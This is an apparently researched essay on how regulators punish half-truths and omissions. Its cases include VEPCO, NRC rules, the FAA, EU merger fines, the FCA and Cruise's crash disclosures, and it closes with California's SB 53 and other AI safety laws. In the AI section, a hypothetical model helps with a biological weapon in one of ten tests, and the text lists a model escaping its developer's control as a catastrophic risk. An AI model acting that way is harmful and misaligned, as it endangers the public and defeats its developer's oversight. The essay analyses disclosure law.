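In 1970 a local geology professor told VEPCO's resident engineer that the site had serious faulting. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975), the engineer did not understand what this meant and did not tell his superiors. POGO, an advocacy group, says that two other geologists had already verified the discovery, and that VEPCO's construction contractor found an extension of the fault in 1971.

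On April 30, 1973, about a week after beginning its own study of the fault, VEPCO issued a safety report denying that there was any known or suspected faulting in the site's rock.

VEPCO also twice failed to present evidence of suspected faulting at hearings before the licensing board, the panel that considered its construction permits. It did not give its geology consultant's reports to the board or the regulator's staff.

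Some of the staff apparently knew about the problem in 1973 anyway. An NRC memo records a later dispute over whether and when VEPCO had told them that the feature was a "fault" rather than a "chlorite seam", a band of green mineral in the rock.

A citizens' group, the North Anna Environmental Coalition, raised the matter in August 1973. Investigators then confirmed that a fault ran through the excavations for all four reactors. The regulator decided in June 1974 that the fault was inactive and harmless, and let construction continue. But a licensing board looked into what VEPCO had said, and in 1975 it found 12 "material false statements". It fined the company $60,000, the maximum of $5,000 for each statement.

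### Why omissions counted and intent did not

The Atomic Energy Act let the regulator penalize "any material false statement" in a license application. VEPCO argued that it had believed its statements, and nobody disputed this. When the case reached the full Commission in 1976, it held that:

- an omission could be a material false statement, because the Commission needed full information to do its job;
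- a company could be liable without knowing that its statement was false;
- a fact was material if a reasonable member of the staff should consider it.

In *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), the Fourth Circuit upheld this reading.

The licensing board had given the best reason for ignoring intent, which is that a fine can deter ignorance by making a company work harder to find out what it knows, even though it cannot deter an innocent mistake. The board also held VEPCO responsible for what its engineer had heard, since the company could otherwise avoid liability by failing to pass bad news upward. Courts have been reluctant to combine employees' knowledge in this way to prove fraud. The difference makes sense because a fine for an inadequate report, unlike a finding of fraud, does not label anyone dishonest.

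The Commission upheld the charges on only seven of the 19 disputed statements and reduced the total fines to $32,500, so at least one fine was below the $5,000 maximum. It dismissed two charges about a consultant's opinion because he had held the opinion sincerely and based it on competent investigations.

Even the original fine was small for a company that had invested $600 million in the site. The coalition had asked for $705,000. The Environmental Law Reporter argued that the board should have considered suspending VEPCO's permits, and criticized the board for relying on the fact that the fault had turned out to be harmless. That criticism seems fair, because the regulator needs to assess a hazard before anyone knows whether it is harmless.

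A much harsher 1977 Justice Department memo concluded that both VEPCO and members of the regulator's staff had covered up the faulting, according to SEJ's *Memo Says Utility, U.S. Covered Up Fault Line's Existence*. The Department nevertheless recommended against prosecuting VEPCO. The memo attracted attention in 2011, after a nearby earthquake shut down the reactors, and the company replied that all parties had agreed it never intended to deceive (quoted in Claims Journal's *Va. Nuclear Plant Owner Knew of Faulting*, 2011). A rule that ignores intent lets a regulator act even when it cannot establish whether a company meant to deceive.

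A court today might reject the Fourth Circuit's reading of "false". In *Thompson*, the Supreme Court declined to extend the word to misleading statements, and silence is even further from a false statement. But the NRC no longer depends on that reading, because it wrote the duty into its regulations in 1987.

### The NRC's two duties

By late 1986 the NRC had taken action over material false statements in about 25 cases, which its chairman listed for a congressman (Zech, 1986). In one, the Cleveland Electric Illuminating Company gave an incomplete answer about its use of herbicides and did not correct the staff when they used it in an environmental report. In another, Pacific Gas & Electric did not tell a licensing board about an audit of a contractor's quality program while the board was gathering evidence on quality.

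The NRC was applying the label "material false statement" to innocent mistakes, although most people took it to mean a lie. The Commission feared that this could discourage companies from providing information. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1987) records the Commission's decision to reserve the label for egregious cases and to penalize other incomplete submissions under a new rule.

The NRC's *§ 50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), usually cited as 10 CFR 50.9, contains two duties:

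- **Completeness.** Information that an applicant or licensee gives the NRC, or has to keep in its records, must be "complete and accurate in all material respects".
- **Notification.** An applicant or licensee must tell the NRC within two working days about information it has identified as having a significant implication for public health and safety or for national security. This covers only facts that no other rule requires it to report.

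The completeness duty would cover the chemical company's list of nine successful valve tests, regardless of what its author knew. But the duty applies only to information a company submits or must record, so it does not require a company that has submitted nothing about valves to submit anything about them. The notification duty does require companies to volunteer information, but a company violates it only if it "has identified" the information as significant.

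That wording can give operators a reason not to investigate. Suppose one operator studies a strange vibration in a pump, concludes that it is dangerous and tells nobody, while another notices the same vibration and decides not to study it. The first has broken the notification duty but the second probably has not, although the public is no safer. The duty might also not have applied to VEPCO's engineer, who heard about the fault without seeing its importance.

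When the Commission proposed this wording, critics said that "significant" was too vague. The Commission kept the word and replied that licensees would not have to guess what the NRC might consider material, since they had to report only what they themselves had recognized as significant. It also said that a licensee could not escape the rule just by denying that it had recognized a danger, because objective signs could show whether it had. Those signs would not help if nobody had recognized the danger.

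Other nuclear rules reduce the problem by requiring companies to investigate, which makes a duty to report work much better. One, known as Part 21, requires companies to evaluate certain defects and report the serious ones. The NRC's 1987 enforcement policy listed an inadequate or missing review as a violation if a proper review would have led to a Part 21 report.

The NRC's 1987 rule also did not address vendors and contractors. In 2013, a petitioner asked the agency to extend the completeness duty to them. The agency initially thought the idea worth pursuing but later dropped it. According to ExchangeMonitor's *RadWaste Monitor Vol. 12 No. 40*, the NRC had found only one case of safety-significant bad information in a technical report that its existing rules did not address.

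### What Congress required after the 737 MAX

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Instead of a general duty of completeness, it gave the FAA a list. The disclosure section, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, directs the FAA to require manufacturers of large passenger airplanes to submit five categories of "safety critical information":

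1. how any system works, and how it can fail, if it can control the plane or change its path or speed without a command from the crew;
2. the same details for the autopilot and automatic throttle;
3. any failure or operating condition that the manufacturer expects to be hazardous or catastrophic;
4. any handling problem that would break the rules if software did not correct it;
5. safety assessments for these systems and for anything else whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

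MCAS fits the first and fourth categories almost exactly. The law also requires manufacturers to disclose new information or design changes that would "materially alter" an earlier submission, so Boeing would have had to report the expansion of MCAS. The FAA must also ensure that flight manuals describe any system in the first category, so nobody could again persuade the agency to omit one.

A manufacturer that knowingly violates these provisions faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The FAA must also revoke the airline pilot certificate of anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about these subjects on a manufacturer's behalf. The revocation rule seems aimed at technical pilots like Mark Forkner. But it again uses the word "false", so a pilot who sent a literally true but misleading email could rely on *Thompson*.

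The FAA has been slow to put the law into effect. In *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024), it proposed a binding rule that would give manufacturers three business days to report a material change. They would have to report to the FAA itself, not to the company employees who often approve designs on its behalf. The proposal also changed "any" to "all" in the first category, so that manufacturers would provide "all, not just selected, information".

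For planes that already have approval, the duty would cover only "known" information, which the FAA defined as anything known to a current manager, a responsible agent, an FAA designee or any employee involved in certification. This is a practical answer to the problem of collective knowledge, since a company could not plead ignorance just because the engineer who knew was not the person who wrote to the FAA, but it would not have to question every former employee.

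The FAA was still working on the rule in March 2026, when it signed *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, a notice extending a nonbinding interim policy from 2023. Until the rule is final, a manufacturer could argue that no requirement binds it, because the statute directs the FAA to impose the duty and leaves the form and timing to the agency.

The policy usefully defines a material alteration to include anything that could affect an assumption about pilot training, which is the kind of assumption Boeing left uncorrected by staying silent. But neither the statute nor the notice requires the manufacturer to tell the office that sets the training, so Boeing could still have told another part of the FAA and argued that it had told the Administrator.

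### Fines in European merger cases

The European Commission, which reviews large mergers in the European Union, relies heavily on what the merging companies tell it. It can fine a company up to 1 percent of its turnover for intentionally or negligently giving incorrect or misleading information.

When Facebook asked for approval to buy WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. Two years later WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities. The Commission found that automatic matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. In May 2017 it fined the company €110 million for two infringements, one in its notification and the other in its reply to a question.

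According to the European Commission's *Mergers* (2017), officials would have approved the deal even with correct information, because they had also assessed it on the assumption that matching was possible. Under *Escobar*, such evidence could defeat a claim for lack of materiality, but in merger cases companies owe the Commission correct information whether or not it affects the outcome.

The Sigma-Aldrich case was much closer to a half-truth. The German company Merck wanted to buy Sigma-Aldrich, an American supplier of laboratory chemicals, and the two agreed to sell part of Sigma-Aldrich's European business to protect competition. The Commission wanted the sale to include related research. Sigma-Aldrich and a Swiss partner were developing iCap, a smart bottle cap for some of the products in the business being sold.

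*Just How Honest Does One Have to be with the Commission?* (Vande Walle, 2022) describes how Sigma-Aldrich avoided disclosing its iCap project. The company seems to have quickly identified iCap as relevant. After an evening conference call that included specialist lawyers, it classified iCap as "packaging R&D" rather than "product R&D", then wrote to the Commission only about product R&D, without mentioning the distinction. When the Commission asked about research agreements with other companies, Sigma-Aldrich replied that it had no formal ones for its "current" products. This was arguably true, since iCap was not yet on sale.

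The buyer, Honeywell, later discovered that it had not received iCap and complained. In 2021 the Commission rejected the literal-truth defense and fined Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million for three infringements. Vande Walle contrasts this with American perjury law, under which an evasive but true answer is not a crime. He found no explanation in the decision for why the fine was so much lower than Facebook's or the €52 million that General Electric paid in 2019 for a similar offense.

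The merger rules mainly punish incorrect and misleading information rather than silence. But companies have to answer specific questions, and Sigma-Aldrich's form included one about "any innovations or new products" planned in the business it was selling. Leaving iCap out made the answer misleading. A regulator that asks the right questions can therefore punish many omissions under a rule against half-truths.

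Europe's rules for investigating cartels and other antitrust violations expressly cover "incomplete" replies. The European Commission imposed its first fine for an incomplete reply in September 2025, against the artificial-turf maker Eurofield. Debevoise's *European Commission Imposes First Fine for Incomplete Information in Antitrust Probe* (2025) notes that officials had warned Eurofield that its first reply might be incomplete. Eurofield and its former parent together paid only about €172,000, according to MLex's *Eurofield, Unanime Sport see text of EU antitrust decision issued* (2026).

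### What a British regulator would expect to hear

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has the broadest of these rules. Principle 11 of its handbook requires financial firms to be open and cooperative with their regulators and to tell the FCA about anything "of which that regulator would reasonably expect notice", even if nobody has asked.

A firm can breach this standard even if it did not recognize that the information was important. In 2010 the FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), fined Goldman Sachs's London company £17.5 million, partly under Principle 11. The company had not told the FSA that American regulators were investigating a mortgage investment and an employee who had since moved to London. The FSA accepted that the company had not set out to hide anything. Its systems had failed to get the news to the people who dealt with the regulator.

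Three years later the FSA fined two companies in the Prudential insurance group a total of £30 million under Principle 11 and a similar rule for listed companies. Prudential had been planning to buy AIA, a large Asian insurer, and told the FSA only after the news leaked in February 2010. About two weeks before the leak, FSA officials had questioned it in detail about its plans for Asia and for raising capital. Prudential had considered telling the FSA and wrongly decided not to, partly because it feared leaks.

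Unlike the NRC's notification duty, Principle 11 gives firms a reason to find out what their own staff know. But it also requires them to predict what an official would expect to hear, which the NRC refused to ask of its licensees in 1987. That seems a reasonable burden for large banks, which have compliance departments and talk to the regulator constantly, but it would be harder on a small firm that barely knows its regulator.

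| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Mental state | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 CFR 50.9, completeness | A material gap or error in a submission or required record | NRC | None required, though fault affects severity | Civil fine or loss of license |
| 10 CFR 50.9, notification | The company identifies a fact as significant | The NRC's regional office | The company must have recognized the fact's significance | Civil fine or loss of license |
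| 2020 aviation statute | Five listed categories, plus material changes | FAA | Knowing violation | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU merger control | Incorrect or misleading information in a filing or reply | European Commission | Intent or negligence | Up to 1% of turnover |
| Principle 11 | Anything the regulator would reasonably expect to hear | FCA | Some fault, but not intent | Public censure or a fine with no fixed limit |

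### Does punishing half-truths reward silence?

If the law punishes half-truths but not pure omissions, a cautious lawyer may advise a client to say less. Suppose the chemical company considers adding an optional page on valves to its waste-water report. If it describes the nine passes, it must also mention the failure or risk liability. Leaving the page out avoids the legal risk of volunteering information, but the inspectorate then learns nothing about the valves.

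The objection is convincing for voluntary statements, which is why *Macquarie* worried people who want companies to warn investors. It is much weaker for applications, since a company that wants a license or a merger has to submit something. In EU merger control, the period for a decision starts only once the notification is complete, so withholding required information delays the deal. If the Commission approves a merger based on incorrect information, it can revoke the approval, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*.

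In the *Management Science* model, a broad definition of half-truths led managers to reveal more, which is some theoretical evidence against the objection. But those managers wanted to impress investors. A company that already has its license and isn't applying for anything may have no similar reason to disclose information, and a duty to notify is most valuable in that situation.

### Floods of paper and careful lawyers

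Critics of the NRC's 1987 rule predicted that cautious licensees would "flood the Commission" with information. One warned of a "compliance nightmare" if the standard applied to every internal file. The NRC replied that the rule did not require new records, and that companies already had to keep the required ones accurately.

There is little evidence on the actual burden of these rules. The FAA expected its rule to cost little because manufacturers already submit most of the information, but that was a forecast by the agency proposing the rule. In *M&A*, the law firm A&L Goodbody responded to the Sigma-Aldrich fine by advising merging companies to "err on the side of caution", because it can be hard to tell what is relevant. Critics predict this behavior, but the advice does not show how many extra pages the European Commission has had to read.

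Good rules can limit the volume of information submitted in several ways. A materiality standard excludes trivial information. The FAA lists what companies should send and, in its policy, asks them to label safety-critical information, which makes it harder to hide a dangerous fact in a technical appendix. It also asks to hear about design changes only once they have become more likely than not.

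A regulator can also be lenient about honest mistakes. Under the NRC's 1987 policy, a company would generally face no penalty if it found and corrected an error before the agency relied on the information or asked about it. This gives an engineer who discovers a missing test result a good reason to report it at once, and gives the company's lawyers less reason to spend weeks checking every sentence of a document before submitting it.

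Lawyers can also narrow a disclosure instead of lengthening it. Sigma-Aldrich left a relevant project out of a short answer to the Commission by distinguishing packaging from products. The Commission judged the answer by the question it had asked, and fined the company as a result.

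## Cruise's crash video and the fact it did not point out

Sigma-Aldrich kept iCap out of its answers. Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), instead tried handing over the crucial fact and leaving the regulator to notice it in October 2023.

On the evening of October 2, a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against a red light and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. The Cruise car's software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The Nissan's driver fled. Cruise later paid the woman $8 million, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024).

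The fullest account of what Cruise told officials is a January 2024 report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise and GM, which Cruise filed with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024). The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. The report is therefore better evidence of what Cruise's staff knew than of what officials saw.

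### What Cruise knew before the briefings

On the night of the crash, Cruise's executives had only a 14-second video, which ended before the dragging. Early news stories blamed the Cruise car and did not mention the Nissan, and the executives spent much of the night trying to correct them.

At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, an engineering director, posted in an internal chat channel with 77 employees that technical data suggested the car might have moved one or two car lengths with the woman underneath. Staff discussed this at two meetings between 6 and 7 a.m., with 109 people attending in total. At 6:28 they received a link to a 45-second video that showed nine camera views side by side, one of which included the dragging.

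Cruise planned to play this video to officials and wait for questions, an approach employees described as letting "the video speak for itself". Before the first federal briefing, the team chose the full version so that nobody could accuse it of "hiding the ball". According to notes from that preparation, a deputy general counsel considered the dragging the "biggest issue candidly". The team drafted an answer in case anyone asked about the dragging, but nobody planned to bring it up.

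### What each recipient saw and heard

Wood presented the video remotely at all four of the next day's meetings. The first was with an adviser to San Francisco's mayor, and the video played twice over a poor connection. The Cruise vice president who attended recalled that the adviser noticed the car move again but did not ask about dragging.

Cruise next met with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. The video kept freezing or blacking out, and at least two participants recalled that Wood once paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Wood said or agreed that the last thing anyone would want to do was move the car with a pedestrian underneath. He was probably talking about the rescue, when first responders had told Cruise to keep the car still. But officials who had not seen the pullover could easily have concluded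 that the car never moved, and nobody from Cruise corrected them. A Cruise lawyer told a colleague afterward that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. Cruise sent NHTSA the full file at 1:40 p.m., after the agency asked for it.

People disagree most about the third meeting, with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. All but one of the Cruise employees who remembered which video Wood played said he played the full video, with glitches. The other employee agreed with the DMV that he did not. The agenda linked to a 12-second clip, and a forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought that Wood had probably played the full video, but that officials may well have been unable to see the dragging.

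Ten days later, an official reportedly objected that a new six-camera video Cruise had brought the DMV was not the one they had seen, and asked for the nine-camera view. That objection fits that explanation. Unless the official had seen a copy elsewhere, the DMV had probably watched at least part of the full video on October 3.

Two employees reported hearing that someone who attended the DMV meeting was relieved that officials had not noticed the dragging. Cruise did not give the DMV a copy of the full video until October 13.

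The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which authorizes robotaxis to carry passengers, received only a phone call. In *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause*, Kong (2023), a CPUC analyst, swore that the caller said the car had immediately stopped and contacted remote assistance, and that he did not offer a video. The caller told Quinn Emanuel that he had offered one and she had declined, which some internal messages support. On either account, he did not mention the dragging. According to Dilgassa (2023), another analyst, the CPUC received the video on October 19, in response to its request. Cruise's written answer that day disclosed that the car had pulled out of its lane, but not that the woman was underneath.

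The connection worked for the last meeting, which was with the city's transportation agency, police and fire department. Officials noticed that the car moved a second time, had Wood replay the video as many as half a dozen times, and asked whether the car was moving with the woman under it. Cruise said yes. Two of the four Cruise employees present were also seeing the video for the first time, and one described the moment the car moved again as a "jolt of lightning".

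Journalists saw a 21-second clip that ended around the moment of impact. Cruise's press team also told them that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". This may be literally true, but it is a half-truth because the car then started again and dragged the pedestrian. The team kept saying it into the afternoon, after senior members had learned about the dragging. The head of communications argued that Cruise had no obligation to share anything with the press, which would justify refusing to comment but not making a misleading comment. If Kong's recollection is right, the CPUC heard much the same thing as the journalists.

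### The written reports

NHTSA requires companies to report such crashes within a day and to update the report on the tenth day. On the report form, it asks for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise filed its first report at 2:37 p.m. on October 3 and did not mention the dragging in it.

The paralegal who wrote the report said he had not known that the car dragged the pedestrian. Company policy required approval from the deputy general counsel who had considered the dragging the biggest issue that morning. One edit changed "launching" the pedestrian in front of the car to "deflecting" her, but nobody discussed adding the dragging.

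For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the crash, especially about the woman's condition. One replied that there was none, referring only to her condition. The paralegal then reported to NHTSA that there were no updates. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on November 3, after GM pressed it to.

Some employees thought that the form covered only the collision, which is hard to reconcile with the words "post-crash". Another explanation was that NHTSA already had the facts. In late October a Cruise lawyer drafted an answer for employees stating that the company had shown NHTSA the full video at the meeting, although he had written on October 3 that the video cut out. Cruise did not use his answer, but the draft shows how easily a company can claim to have shown a regulator something it only tried to show.

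### What the authorities decided

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* listed among the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the order, the misrepresentation was that Cruise had not disclosed the pullover to the DMV on October 3. Bloomberg News reported that the DMV had learned of the pullover from NHTSA. Cruise replied that it had shown DMV officials the full video several times, and the DMV stood by its order.

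The CPUC's Rule 1.1 forbids misleading the commission "by an artifice or false statement of fact or law". The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) applied the rule to the omission of essential facts, whether or not the company meant to mislead. It alleged that Cruise had withheld a full account for 15 days, and it objected to a blog post in which Cruise claimed to have "proactively shared information" with the CPUC, including the full video.

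Cruise offered to settle for $75,000. At a hearing in February 2024, the judge asked why it should pay less than the maximum, and the company's president immediately raised the offer to $112,500, as Local News Matters reported. That came to $7,500 for each of the 15 days, according to Claims Journal (2024). The CPUC accepted the settlement in June without conducting the independent investigation that San Francisco's transportation agency had requested.

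The federal penalties were for the written reports. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024, Cruise paid $1.5 million and accepted at least two years of extra reporting. According to the order, NHTSA had received the full video before Cruise filed its first report. NHTSA still maintained that both early reports broke its rules, because Cruise knew about the dragging and left it out.

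In November 2024 Cruise also entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement and paid a $500,000 fine. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company admitted providing a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" NHTSA's investigation. In the prosecutors' view, the omission made the report inaccurate because the form had asked what happened after the crash.

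This admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion that the evidence did not show anyone at Cruise had tried to mislead regulators. But that conclusion was provisional and relied heavily on Cruise's own employees, and Cruise made the admission to avoid prosecution. The charge also lists "influence" as an alternative, and a company can try to influence an investigation without expecting to hide a fact the investigators already have on video. No court has decided what anyone at Cruise intended.

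### Does playing the video disclose the dragging?

Cruise's best evidence is its meeting with the city agencies, where the video played properly and officials saw the car move again and asked the right questions without prompting. Cruise also gave NHTSA the file that afternoon, and Quinn Emanuel thought it implausible that the company would give one regulator the video while trying to hide its contents from another. A senior member of Cruise's government affairs team defended the NHTSA briefing by saying that officials could have asked questions then or after they received the file. Dan Luu, an engineer who wrote a commentary on the report, argued that Cruise's behavior was normal in the technology industry and probably more open than that of most big firms.

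San Francisco's transportation agency objected to using the city meeting as evidence of good faith. Its *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2024) also noted that Cruise had conceded that good faith was irrelevant to whether the company had broken Rule 1.1.

Even if Cruise acted in good faith, that only helps show that it did not set out to deceive anyone, not that officials learned about the dragging. Two Cruise executives apparently missed it while the video was playing. The vice president at the mayor's office meeting said she saw the car move again but did not notice the dragging. The chief legal officer, at the DMV meeting, watched the officials' reactions instead of the screen. Some of the officials reportedly had their heads in their hands, but he said he left without knowing about the dragging.

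The spoken summaries made the omission worse. Cruise's employees described the crash up to the collision and emphasized the Nissan's role. An official would expect a summary to include the worst thing the car did, so one that ended at the collision was a half-truth unless the video showed the rest. Once the connection failed, Cruise could no longer count on the video to show it, and its employees knew about the glitches.

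Showing someone a fact should count as telling them if they would probably notice it without help and the company has no reason to think they missed it. The city meeting passes this test. The file Cruise sent to NHTSA also passes, because a safety investigator who has asked for a 45-second video can be expected to watch all of it. An NHTSA official later told Cruise that the agency had learned about the dragging from that file. The briefings to NHTSA and the DMV fail the test, because Cruise had good reason to doubt that officials had seen the end of the video.

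An offer to show a video is even weaker as disclosure. If the CPUC's analyst did decline one, she had already heard an account that left out the dragging, and she may have been told that the car stopped immediately. She would have had little reason to think the video contained anything more.

A video also cannot replace a written description that a regulator has specifically required. The official who later compares hundreds of crash reports will rely on the text and may not have seen the video.

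Regulators should get video as well as a written description. SFMTA argued that complete video and audio are usually the best evidence about a driverless crash, and may be the best check on what the company says. Cruise's use of the word "deflecting" shows why that check is useful. NHTSA and the DMV needed both the full video and a sentence stating that the car had moved about 20 feet with the woman underneath.

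### A crucial result in a long appendix

Suppose the chemical company sends the inspectorate a 2,000-page file. The summary describes nine successful valve tests. The tenth test, in which a valve stuck, appears only on page 1,640, in a table of pressure readings. The company can truthfully say that it submitted every result.

This is worse than Cruise's video in one respect. Anyone who watches a 45-second video to the end has at least been shown the dragging, but nobody reads 2,000 pages with equal care. Inspectors use the summary to decide which pages to study, and a summary that lists nine passes gives them no reason to study the valve readings. The summary is a half-truth that the table corrects only for someone who finds the right row.

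The company's defense is stronger if the inspectorate routinely recalculates every result from the raw data, because its specialists will then look at the table first and probably find the failure. It is also stronger if the summary says that the company ran ten tests and gives the page number for the results, since a reader who sees only nine passes will know to look for the tenth.

A company cannot put everything on the first page, but it can give a fact roughly the prominence that its own staff gave it. Cruise's team had identified the dragging as the biggest issue and prepared an answer about it, so the company could not plausibly claim that it didn't know officials would care. If the valve company's engineers held an urgent meeting about the tenth test, the result belongs in the summary. A company could exploit this standard by never discussing bad results in writing, so a regulator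 should also ask whether a competent engineer would have seen that the failure could change the regulator's decision.

Including the result somewhere is weak evidence that the company did not mean to hide it. A company determined to conceal a failure would normally leave it out, but it might instead bury the result so that it can point to the page later. Earlier drafts would be more revealing, and if they show that a manager moved the failure from the summary to page 1,640, the inspectorate should ask why.

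## Misleading statements and omissions under AI safety laws

An AI developer decides what goes into the summary of its own safety tests. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has limited that freedom since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places heavier duties on "large" ones with annual revenue above $500 million.

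A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it will assess and manage severe risks from its models. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report, which it can include in a system card (a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to check. Those bodies have little to check if the disclosures are misleading.

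### What SB 53 prohibits

The state's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, reproduced by Public.Law, bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such a statement about whether they are following their frameworks.

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come about in one of a few listed ways, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A misleading statement about a chatbot's effect on teenagers would normally fall outside the ban.

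Suppose a developer tests ten times whether its model will help someone make a biological weapon. The model refuses nine times and helps once, and the developer announces that the model "refused in the following nine tests". Under a law that prohibited only false statements, the developer could cite *Thompson* and argue that its statement was true. SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements, so it covers this half-truth wherever the developer makes it, including in a blog post or an interview.

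SB 53's ban on misleading statements does not cover a developer that says nothing about its tests, because the developer has made no statement. But the law also requires a large developer's transparency report to summarize the catastrophic risk assessments conducted under the developer's framework, and their results. Leaving out the whole assessment would break that rule even if nobody was misled. Much like section 11 of the Securities Act, SB 53 therefore covers a pure omission only when it requires disclosure of the missing item.

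A summary always leaves something out, so developers and the state will probably argue about how much detail the law requires. Smaller frontier developers do not have to summarize their risk assessments.

### Good faith, redactions and fines

A statement does not violate the ban if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If a press officer who has not asked the testers announces that the model refused every dangerous request, she may believe it, but the developer will struggle to show that the statement was reasonable. The reasonableness requirement partly solves the problem of collective knowledge, because California could argue that a reasonable company would have asked its own test team.

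The ban does not explicitly require developers to correct earlier statements. A developer that publishes an accurate report in March and discovers a dangerous behavior in April has not made a new statement. If it repeats the March claim in May, it has made a new statement and can no longer claim good faith. Even for reports of serious incidents, a developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative analysis of the bill. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is much stricter with its licensees.

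SB 53 also lets developers redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Because the redactions are flagged, readers know that something is missing and can ask about it, and the state can later compare the published and full versions.

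The redaction rule does much less about information that was never in the document. A developer that leaves a test out of its summary has redacted nothing, so it has no redaction to disclose. The only protections against such an omission are the duty to summarize results and the ban on misleading statements.

A large developer that breaks these rules can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) reproduces the penalty section, under which only the state's Attorney General can sue to recover the penalty. The section does not define what counts as one violation. It covers only large developers, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to smaller ones too.

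A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in more than $500 million. If the company has a one-in-four chance of being caught, a single fine would deter it only from omissions worth less than $250,000. An earlier version of the bill allowed fines of up to $10 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators lowered the limit and added the good-faith exception in response to the bill's opponents. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

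California did not appear to change the ban in 2026. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for state safety standards, mandatory outside testing and emergency shutdown powers, but these are not yet law. Governor Gavin Newsom had recently signed two bills about the independent organizations and auditors that assess AI systems. The bills may make misleading statements easier to detect without changing which statements are illegal.

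Some people worry that the ban will make companies say less. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that companies are safest if they avoid discussing catastrophic risk in interviews or on their websites. This is a common objection to half-truth rules, and it has some force for voluntary remarks, because a chief executive who speculates frankly about disaster gains little and gives the Attorney General statements to quote against the company. But the good-faith exception protects reasonable speculation, and a large developer must address catastrophic risk in its transparency reports.

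### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements "or omissions" in the documents it required. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to SB 53, and the amended version bans materially false or misleading statements. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

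Removing the word "omissions" probably matters less than it seems, because a developer that leaves a required item out of a required document still breaks the duty to publish it. The original wording would have been more useful when a developer left out a fact that the law did not list but that a reader would have wanted.

Two provisions of the EU AI Act punish supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information. Article 99 covers replies to national authorities and to notified bodies, the organizations that certify some high-risk AI systems. Article 101 covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which the European Commission supervises through its AI Office. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can fine providers of these models, and it can do so only if they acted intentionally or negligently. A company remains responsible for an incomplete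 reply that its lawyers send.

"Incomplete" covers more than "misleading". If the AI Office asks for all ten test results and the developer sends nine, openly withholding the tenth, the reply is incomplete but not misleading. The Commission used a similar rule against Eurofield, the artificial-turf maker. The rule against incomplete replies applies only after an official asks for something, but the Commission can also fine a model provider for breaking other duties, such as reporting serious incidents involving the most powerful models.

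| Law | Half-truths | Pure omissions | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Yes, if material | Only of items the law requires | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Yes, if material | Only of items the law requires | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 (information to authorities) | Yes, in reply to a request | Gaps in a reply to a request | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
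| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Yes, in reply to a request | Gaps in a reply, or of items another provision requires | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

An official who suspects that a developer has left something out is therefore better off under the European law, which lets her ask a question and punish a partial answer. SB 53 better protects the public, which cannot demand answers and has to rely on what developers choose to publish.

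### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

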